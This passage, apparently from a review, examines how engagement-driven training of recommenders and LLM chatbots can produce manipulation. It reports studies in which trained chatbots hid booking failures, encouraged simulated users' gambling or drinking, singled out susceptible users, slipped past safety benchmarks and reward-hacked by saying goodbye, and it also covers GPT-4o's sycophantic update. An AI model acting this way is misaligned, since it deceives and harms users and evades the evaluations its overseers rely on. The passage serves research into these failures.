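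Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic made readers more interested in it, and readers became more loyal when they liked the top article. The recommender, a small neural network, tried to predict which article each reader would click. With population-based training as an outer loop, it became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, interests changed more with the outer loop than without it only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Below that, they changed slightly less. The rotation that had worked in the game did not work here. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows how much an outer loop can add to drift, but not whether real news readers drift.

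Retraining can have a similar effect, according to Carroll and colleagues. Many companies use an ordinary prediction model to estimate a long-term measure for each item, then show the item with the highest estimate. YouTube did this in 2016 with the watch time of whole sessions. Each recommendation looks short-sighted, but if the company keeps retraining the model on the results of its latest recommendations, the process amounts to RL.

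Suppose the exercise app's model predicts the discounted total of opens after each message, using records from users who mostly got praise. The prediction is 5.0 for praise and 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.62 for a single warning followed by praise, so the app starts sending warnings. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, the prediction for warnings rises to 7.2, and the app now follows the RL policy even though it never used an RL algorithm.

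Carroll and colleagues note that the argument depends on accurate predictions and on users whose behaviour doesn't change for other reasons, and that real recommenders also filter and reorder what the model picks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the more cautious claim that retraining and tuning "might exert optimization pressure" towards long-term manipulation, even if the model itself optimises only short-term measures.

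### Which version of the user should judge

Asking users what they want, instead of counting opens, may not solve the problem, because their answers can depend on what the system has already done to them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who tells her digital assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, she may be sincerely happy with the burger, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

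To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process so that the person has a separate reward function for each state of mind. Alice's earlier self and later self can then score the same burger differently. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become. The designers then have to decide whose scores count, and the paper compares eight ways of doing so:

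| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment, as they are then | Favours turning people into users who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything | Gives the system even more reason to change the user |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start, applied to everything | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
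| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the user would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less useful |
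| Privileged reward | That of one self whom somebody has chosen as the right judge | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the user into someone else |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the user could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

RL recommenders that count later engagement come closest to optimising real-time reward. This objective can lead a system to act against the wishes of both the original and the changed user. Suppose someone in their original state scores inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0, while their changed self scores inaction at 25 and the intervention at 20. Both selves want the system to do nothing. But intervening keeps the person in the changed state, where all the scores are higher, so over a long enough period the system gets 20 per step for intervening and 5 for doing nothing.

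Philosophers and economists dispute whether well-being can be compared on one scale across a person's two selves, so a score of 20 rather than 5 may not mean the person is better off. The inference is even weaker for a consumer product, because an anxious user who opens 90% of messages hasn't rated anything and may wish the app would stop sending them.

If only the user's initial preferences count, the system gains nothing by turning him into someone who would rate it more generously. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also push people away from who they originally were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him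 at it, and he is miserable from then on.

ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). The system may change a person only if every self the person could become would find the policy at least as good as having no system. From the policies that pass this test, it picks one where no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. This works well for someone who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, if all their possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. But a single self's objection can block a policy. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, so a personal trainer that followed this rule would never nudge Diana.

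Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They remain "cautiously optimistic", because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is weaker for commercial products, since friends don't usually earn money from each other's attention, and Carroll and colleagues themselves expect commercial pressure to make the problem worse.

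The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Other work narrows the problem instead of looking for a perfect judge. For instance, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising changes in preferences beyond a range considered safe. Designers can also try to exclude from the reward whatever the system earns by changing the user.

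### From incentive to behaviour

A product with an incentive to make users anxious will do so only if it has messages that make people anxious and its training picks up the later effects. Even then, training may produce some other behaviour. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive can be present without being "revealed" to the learner, and revealed without the learner pursuing it. For example, a recommender might keep difficult readers because it can't identify which articles would drive them away, or because it gains more by predicting clicks better.

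Critics can reasonably object that real systems explore too little and don't plan far enough ahead to find strategies like these. Kuaishou's RL adjusts only eight weights, and Twitter's decided only whether to send a notification. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that short horizons should, in theory, keep a system from learning to influence people, because slow changes in people wouldn't be visible within the horizon. Simulations in which RL does learn to manipulate, including one by Kasirzadeh and Evans, don't settle whether real systems would, because simulated users change in whatever ways the researchers programmed.

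The role of planning is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the two-state example any discount factor above 5/9 was enough to favour changing the user, and Kuaishou used 0.95 per visit. The bandit at 0.55 needed no planning. A/B tests can also select for later effects that the algorithm ignores.

Whether exploration is a barrier depends on how the strategy pays off. Suppose the exercise app sends some calm users one warning and others one message of praise, then sends everybody praise for 30 evenings. The warned users will open an average of 17.4 messages and the others 15. By a standard calculation, about 50 users in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a warning made only one calm user in 50 anxious, instead of one in five, the company would need about 2,400 users in each group for the same chance. That is still a small experiment for a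 large company, and at a discount factor of 0.95 such a warning would still increase the expected total reward.

A strategy that raises the reward only after a long sequence of actions is much harder to find. Suppose one warning has no lasting effect, but ten in a row make people anxious. If the app chooses uniformly among three messages, only about 17 users in a million will get ten warnings in their first ten evenings. If it sends warnings just 10% of the time, only one in ten billion will. An algorithm that explores at random would almost certainly never discover the effect. The objection therefore applies mainly to elaborate schemes, and much less to influence that brings some extra reward at every step.

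But employees can supply the sequence themselves. If a product team designs a "ten-day streak challenge" with a warning every evening, the algorithm no longer has to discover ten separate steps. It can try the whole challenge as one more option, and its records will show how often people open the app afterwards.

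## Experiments in which training found manipulative strategies

Several research groups have tested whether training finds manipulative strategies, mostly using simulated users. Testing on real people is slow, expensive and often unethical, because a successful experiment would harm its subjects. Researchers decide how simulated users can change, so these experiments are better evidence of what a learning system can discover by itself than of how real people would respond.

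### A news recommender that polarised its readers

Like Carroll, Dragan and colleagues in their simulations of preference shifts, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender whose users change as they use it. Their imaginary news service has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It shows each reader 30 articles, one at a time, and its reward is 1 for every click. The five readers start with these probabilities of clicking:

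| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulator changes these numbers by one rule. Whenever a left-wing reader gets a right-wing article, it multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist's probabilities never change. The rule simplifies a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

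The recommender's only data are the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number of clicks they got. It has no information about the rule or the probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, then ran 10,000 test sessions with each reader.

The recommender had learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing readers. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which way the reader leaned. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which the readers were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and showed the centrist reader mainly articles they already liked. It used the same three phases with four new readers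 who had different starting probabilities.

A rough calculation shows why this strategy gets more clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong-left reader. If the recommender shows four right-wing articles first, those get only 0.4 expected clicks, but they raise the reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 26 articles then get 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9. Each of the four right-wing articles also raises the expected total. Showing just one at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks and gains about 2.3 over the rest of the session, so a learner that explores at random can find the strategy.

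Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder recommender, which showed random articles for the first third of the session and then only articles from the source with the highest click rate. It received about as much reward as the trained one. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well.

However, ten random articles include three or four from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender polarised its readers too, by accident. With a factor of 1.2, three such articles would raise the strong-left reader's probability from 0.40 to 0.69. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender could get without changing its readers' opinions.

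Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations don't change preferences. A better comparison, based on this definition, would be to train the recommender again with the polarisation rule switched off. They relied on the pattern of recommendations instead. That is fairly convincing here, because it is hard to see why else a trained recommender would show people a long run of articles they rarely click on.

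The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn a polarising strategy from clicks alone. But the simulator strongly favoured such a strategy, because its readers never get annoyed and leave, opposing articles never persuade them, and polarising them is the only way to make them click more.

### Rewards that asked for manipulation

A master's thesis from 2022, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, started from the same finding about opposing views but asked whether somebody could deliberately use a recommender to move people's political beliefs. Each simulated reader has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). An article close to that belief pulls the reader towards it, and a distant one pushes the reader away. Readers who get too many articles they don't want may leave. The thesis compared five recommenders over sessions of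 up to 500 articles, three of them trained by a neural-network version of Q-learning:

| Recommender | What earned a reward | Articles clicked | Readers who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing (no training) | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | Nothing (no training) | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary RL | Any click | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising RL | Clicks on far-left or far-right articles | 59% | 18% |
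| Depolarising RL | Clicks on lean-left, neutral or lean-right articles | 51% | 23% |

The polarising recommender pushed the readers who stayed to the two extremes. It often began by showing moderate readers articles they agreed with, because the simulator gives a recommender more influence over readers who have clicked a lot, and then switched to extreme articles. Sometimes it showed lean-right readers far-left articles, which pushed them further right because simulated readers move away from views distant from their own. It did worst with centrists, about half of whom left.

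The manipulation was deliberate, because the author chose where readers should end up, but the recommender found the tactics by itself. It polarised nearly everyone, yet its click rate was only one percentage point lower than with ordinary RL, which shows that a click rate can reveal little about manipulation.

The ordinary version is more relevant to manipulation that nobody designed. It was rewarded for any click, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, but changed beliefs only slightly on average. Its readers gathered around two moderate positions, one on each side. The typical distance between readers grew a little, while extreme views became rarer.

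The results probably differ because the two simulators calculate clicks differently. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, readers click more after being polarised. In the thesis, a click depends on how close the article is to the reader's belief, so an extremist with extreme articles clicks about as often as a moderate with moderate ones. Moving a reader to an extreme therefore loses clicks along the way and gains none afterwards. Both simulators look reasonable, but only Kasirzadeh and Evans's gave the recommender an incentive to polarise. Whether a real news feed has that incentive depends on whether people with stronger opinions are easier to keep clicking.

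Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan tested deliberate manipulation on real people in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate how people play simple laboratory games, used RL to train an adversary against this imitation, and then had the adversary play new participants. In one game, the adversary decided which of two options would pay out on each turn. It steered people towards the option the researchers had chosen, even though it had to give both the same number of payouts. In a second task, it ordered the trials so that people made more mistakes when they had to hold back a response. In a third, a trust game, it decided how much of a player's investment to return.

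The researchers set the adversary's goals, and laboratory games differ greatly from a social media feed. But the results show that a strategy learned on a model of people can work on real people, which the two news simulations did not test.

### Chatbots rewarded for a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

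Each round of training worked like this:

1. The chatbot had a batch of conversations, typically 160 for each kind of situation.
2. The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160, that is ten of each.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
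5. The updated chatbot started the next batch.

For the fourth step they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It learns from separate good and bad examples, so it suits products where people rate single replies rather than compare two answers to the same question.

They ran this loop in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
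| Therapy talk | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or drinking | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Replies that didn't mention an error | To hide the failure |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
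| Political questions | The user asks about a political issue and reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the action advice. It explored only through random variation in its replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wants to hear that it is all right to take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after she wins. The trained chatbot calls her plan "clever" and says it is proud of her.

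The booking assistant learned three ways to avoid admitting an error. It claimed the booking had gone through, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if no error had occurred. The user couldn't see the tool's output, so a false confirmation could earn the same rating as a true one.

The setting also left the chatbot few honest ways to please users. The tool failed every time, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, whereas a real assistant could offer to try again in ten minutes. The action-advice setting is artificial too, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does.

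The results seem to extend to other models and training methods. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In early tests, a simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

Like the bandit that made its users anxious, the chatbots needed very little planning to manipulate users. They were trained on a single reply in two settings and on a pair of replies in the other two. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that they saw no significant increase in harm over the short versions. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't test this.

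### Finding the users who can be manipulated

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for the booking assistant, since users cannot see a hidden error, but not for therapy, since many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate good advice higher. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", gave positive feedback for harmful encouragement, and the others did not.

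Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, similar to what some commercial chatbots store in memory. The profiles of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other profiles described people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group got smaller.

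Some invented ratings show why a chatbot would learn to treat the two groups differently:

| | Harmful encouragement | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible user | 9 | 4 |
| Other user | 2 | 8 |

If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everybody gets an average rating of 2.14, giving everybody good advice gets 7.92, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 8.02. The gain over good advice for everybody would be hard to notice in average ratings. But the training loop learns only from the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, so if the susceptible users give the highest ratings, that 2% could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples. Something similar could happen in a real product if these users press thumbs-up more often than other people.

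In the main experiment, the word "gullible" or something close to it was often in the profile. Williams and colleagues therefore checked whether the chatbot needed such an obvious clue. For these tests, half of the users were susceptible:

- In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the original profiles. The researchers think the word "gullible" may have made it more careful.
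- In another, there were no profiles, and the opening messages gave only faint hints. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart when it had one reply, but had no trouble when it had two.
- In a third, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn about the user only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

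Therefore, even if a company deleted every mention of loneliness or addiction from its user profiles, training could still pick up on a harmless-looking detail that correlates with generous ratings.

It is less clear that this would work when susceptible users are rare and the clues are poor. The 2% result comes from the original profiles, which were designed to separate the groups, while the tests with less obvious clues used groups of equal size. With the invented ratings above, harmful encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be susceptible.

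Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 90% of them use a certain phrase in their messages. If 1% of other users also write it, a user who writes it is 65% likely to be susceptible, and targeting those users gets a better expected rating than good advice. If 5% of other users write it, the likelihood falls to 27%, and good advice gets the better expected rating. Williams and colleagues similarly say that, for the users with identical opening messages, the rates of harm would probably change with the proportion of susceptible users. How far the 2% result applies to a real product therefore depends on how well the product's data predict which responses each user will reward.

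Companies also train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues think this makes targeting harder, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate a reply and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would have been very expensive and encouraging real people's addictions would have raised ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real annotators on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative guide to what would happen with users. That seems reasonable for deception about facts, but the study is weaker evidence about therapy, since getting someone to accept a wrong answer is quite different from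 getting them to welcome encouragement to drink.

### Why the harm was hard to see

General tests may not catch such a chatbot before its release, because they don't include the particular users and situations that bring out the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The models often scored about the same as before training, even when all their simulated users had been susceptible. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users, there was no difference at all.

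Two attempts to prevent the harm helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With this filtering, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

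To see how a trained chatbot justified its replies, the researchers had one trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning in private before each answer, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the profile. It often openly expressed the chatbot's willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit, but it rarely stated a harmful aim. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

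They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The chatbot's reasoning usually expressed concern for users rather than a plan to hurt them. Under the behavioural definition of intent described earlier, the stronger evidence is that the chatbot consistently treated otherwise identical users differently depending on what each would reward.

### Competing for an audience

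In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to beat a competitor in front of an audience, whereas the chatbots above had to please one user at a time. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, each of whom chose the message they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The researchers instructed the models to be truthful and keep to the facts provided.

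El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains measure how often the trained model beat the untrained one, not real purchases or votes. A gain of 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of their contests.

The sales and election figures also combine different training runs. The run with the 6.3% sales gain had 5.7% more deceptive marketing, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from a run with a 5.9% sales gain. In the election task, the run that gained 4.9% had 26.2% more disinformation, and the run with 22.3% more disinformation gained only 2.4%.

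The rises in deception are relative to small starting numbers. These are the results for text feedback, with GPT-4o as the judge of whether a message misrepresented the facts:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
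| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Each percentage covers 1,024 messages, so Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's deceptive social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much too large an increase to dismiss as chance. The published standard deviations don't show whether training the models again would give similar results, because they come from running only the GPT-4o check three times.

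The check is another source of uncertainty. Its agreement with human judgements was good, at 88 of 100 messages, but only about twenty of the messages were sales pitches. Because only around 1% of pitches count as deceptive, even a 1% false alarm rate would make a large difference, and a sample this small couldn't detect it.

The better argument for a general effect is that most of the changes went in the same direction. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, with Llama's social media disinformation the one exception. (Including populism is debatable, since a populist statement can be sincere and accurate. El and Zou count it because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people.)

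This pattern weakened in a repeat of the experiment that described the audience by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. The models' win rates improved about as much as before, or more. On average, misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average, but only because it jumped in one of the four training runs. It fell in the other three. Models can therefore get better at winning over an audience without becoming less honest.

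The examples suggest that the dishonesty arises when the model adds or changes factual details. In pitches for a Garmin watch case, the untrained model made no claim about the material, one trained version mentioned "high-quality materials", and the text-feedback version said the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, the text-feedback version gave the death toll as 80 when the news article said at least 78.

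Such details make a message more specific, and the simulated audience could not check them because it saw only the two competing messages. As with the booking assistant, there was no penalty for a false statement. El and Zou note that real people can use outside knowledge and punish a fabrication, which might reduce the problem. People would probably be better at spotting an exaggerated claim about a famous product than a false claim about what an unfamiliar watch's case is made of.

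El and Zou tested one result on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the description by the text-feedback version of Llama over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. The models' gains in persuasion can therefore carry over from simulated people to real ones.

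Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o labelled deceptive by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to account for a gain of six points. Most of the gain must have come from something else in the writing, so the extra deception in this task looks more like a by-product of training than the cause of the gain.

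## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Companies have trained live products much as Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users, but with reactions from real people.

### From a reaction to a reward

A reaction usually becomes a training signal in three steps. First, the company logs each reply, the conversation before it and what the user did next, such as pressing a thumbs-up, asking for a different answer or leaving. Second, engineers train a reward model to predict that reaction from the conversation and the reply. Third, they have the chatbot write several replies to the same message, score them with the reward model, and train the chatbot to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

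Engineers need the reward model because training produces huge numbers of new replies that no user has seen.

### Chai and the length of a conversation

An early example is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled replies automatically. One rule counted a reply as a success if the user went on chatting, so the last reply or two in every conversation counted as failures. Another rule counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to get a different one.

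Chai left out the third step. The chatbot itself stayed the same. It wrote four replies each time, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This limits how much the behaviour users see can change. If 5% of the chatbot's replies begged the user to stay, and the reward model always put those first, users would see such a reply about 19% of the time. Repeated training could raise that figure much further.

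In a 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

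The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two rows is probably real. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have done more to bring them back than keeping them talking did.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who chat for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, but did not measure whether users were better off. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be. The researchers planned to train the chatbot itself next, using each new batch of conversations to update both it and the reward model.

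### Meta and the heart button

Meta has published an example of all three steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions to Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week. They controlled for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day. The evidence is still a correlation across users, and the same kind of check misled Thumbtack. Cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, whatever the chatbot writes.

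The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough to learn from. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to win hearts, so this result couldn't show how well the reward model would predict hearts for a chatbot trained to maximise its scores.

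The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

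| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

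The helpfulness scores fell by about 5% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, and under the standard interpretation of such scores, a gap of 0.25 is a modest loss, meaning that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. The paper's introduction says the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results don't support that for the version that gained 28%.

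Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training with it mostly changed the chatbots' tone. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The original chatbot asks what is on their mind, while the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offers reassurance and a list of resources but asks no questions.

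The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, sometimes before the conversation was over. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training favoured lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish several times, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye every time. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

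This is reward hacking, but it probably explains little of the gain. At the highest weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If each had twice the average chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a fault.

A chatbot trained on hearts learns to end conversations. Chai's rule would have had the opposite effect, because it counts the last reply of a conversation as a failure and so gives the chatbot an incentive to keep the user chatting. Either effect can occur without the company intending it.

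Han and colleagues broke the gains down by type of conversation but not by type of user. Their reward model takes in up to ten turns of a conversation, which could be enough to learn which users respond to which kinds of reply. If the chatbot had learned to treat a small group differently, as in the experiment with 2% susceptible users, these averages probably wouldn't show it.

### OpenAI and the flattering update

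OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

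An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change to the reward gives approval 15% of the total weight, the honest reply still wins by 0.725 to 0.645, so engineers testing that change alone would find nothing wrong. The same is true of a second change that also gives approval 15%. Together, the two changes raise approval's weight to 30%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.65.

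Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally showed good results. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively, a decision the company later called wrong.

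Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported how users in that test had behaved. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the responses of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

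The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much clearer warning, though the two accounts may differ because of what each counts as testing.

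A LessWrong post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, compares such a decision to a step of RL, because the company keeps an update only if retention improves. This is the outer loop described earlier, although choosing among a handful of versions applies far less optimisation pressure than training on a huge number of replies. In this case, training and selection probably worked together. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made candidates more agreeable, and the A/B test favoured a candidate that people returned to.

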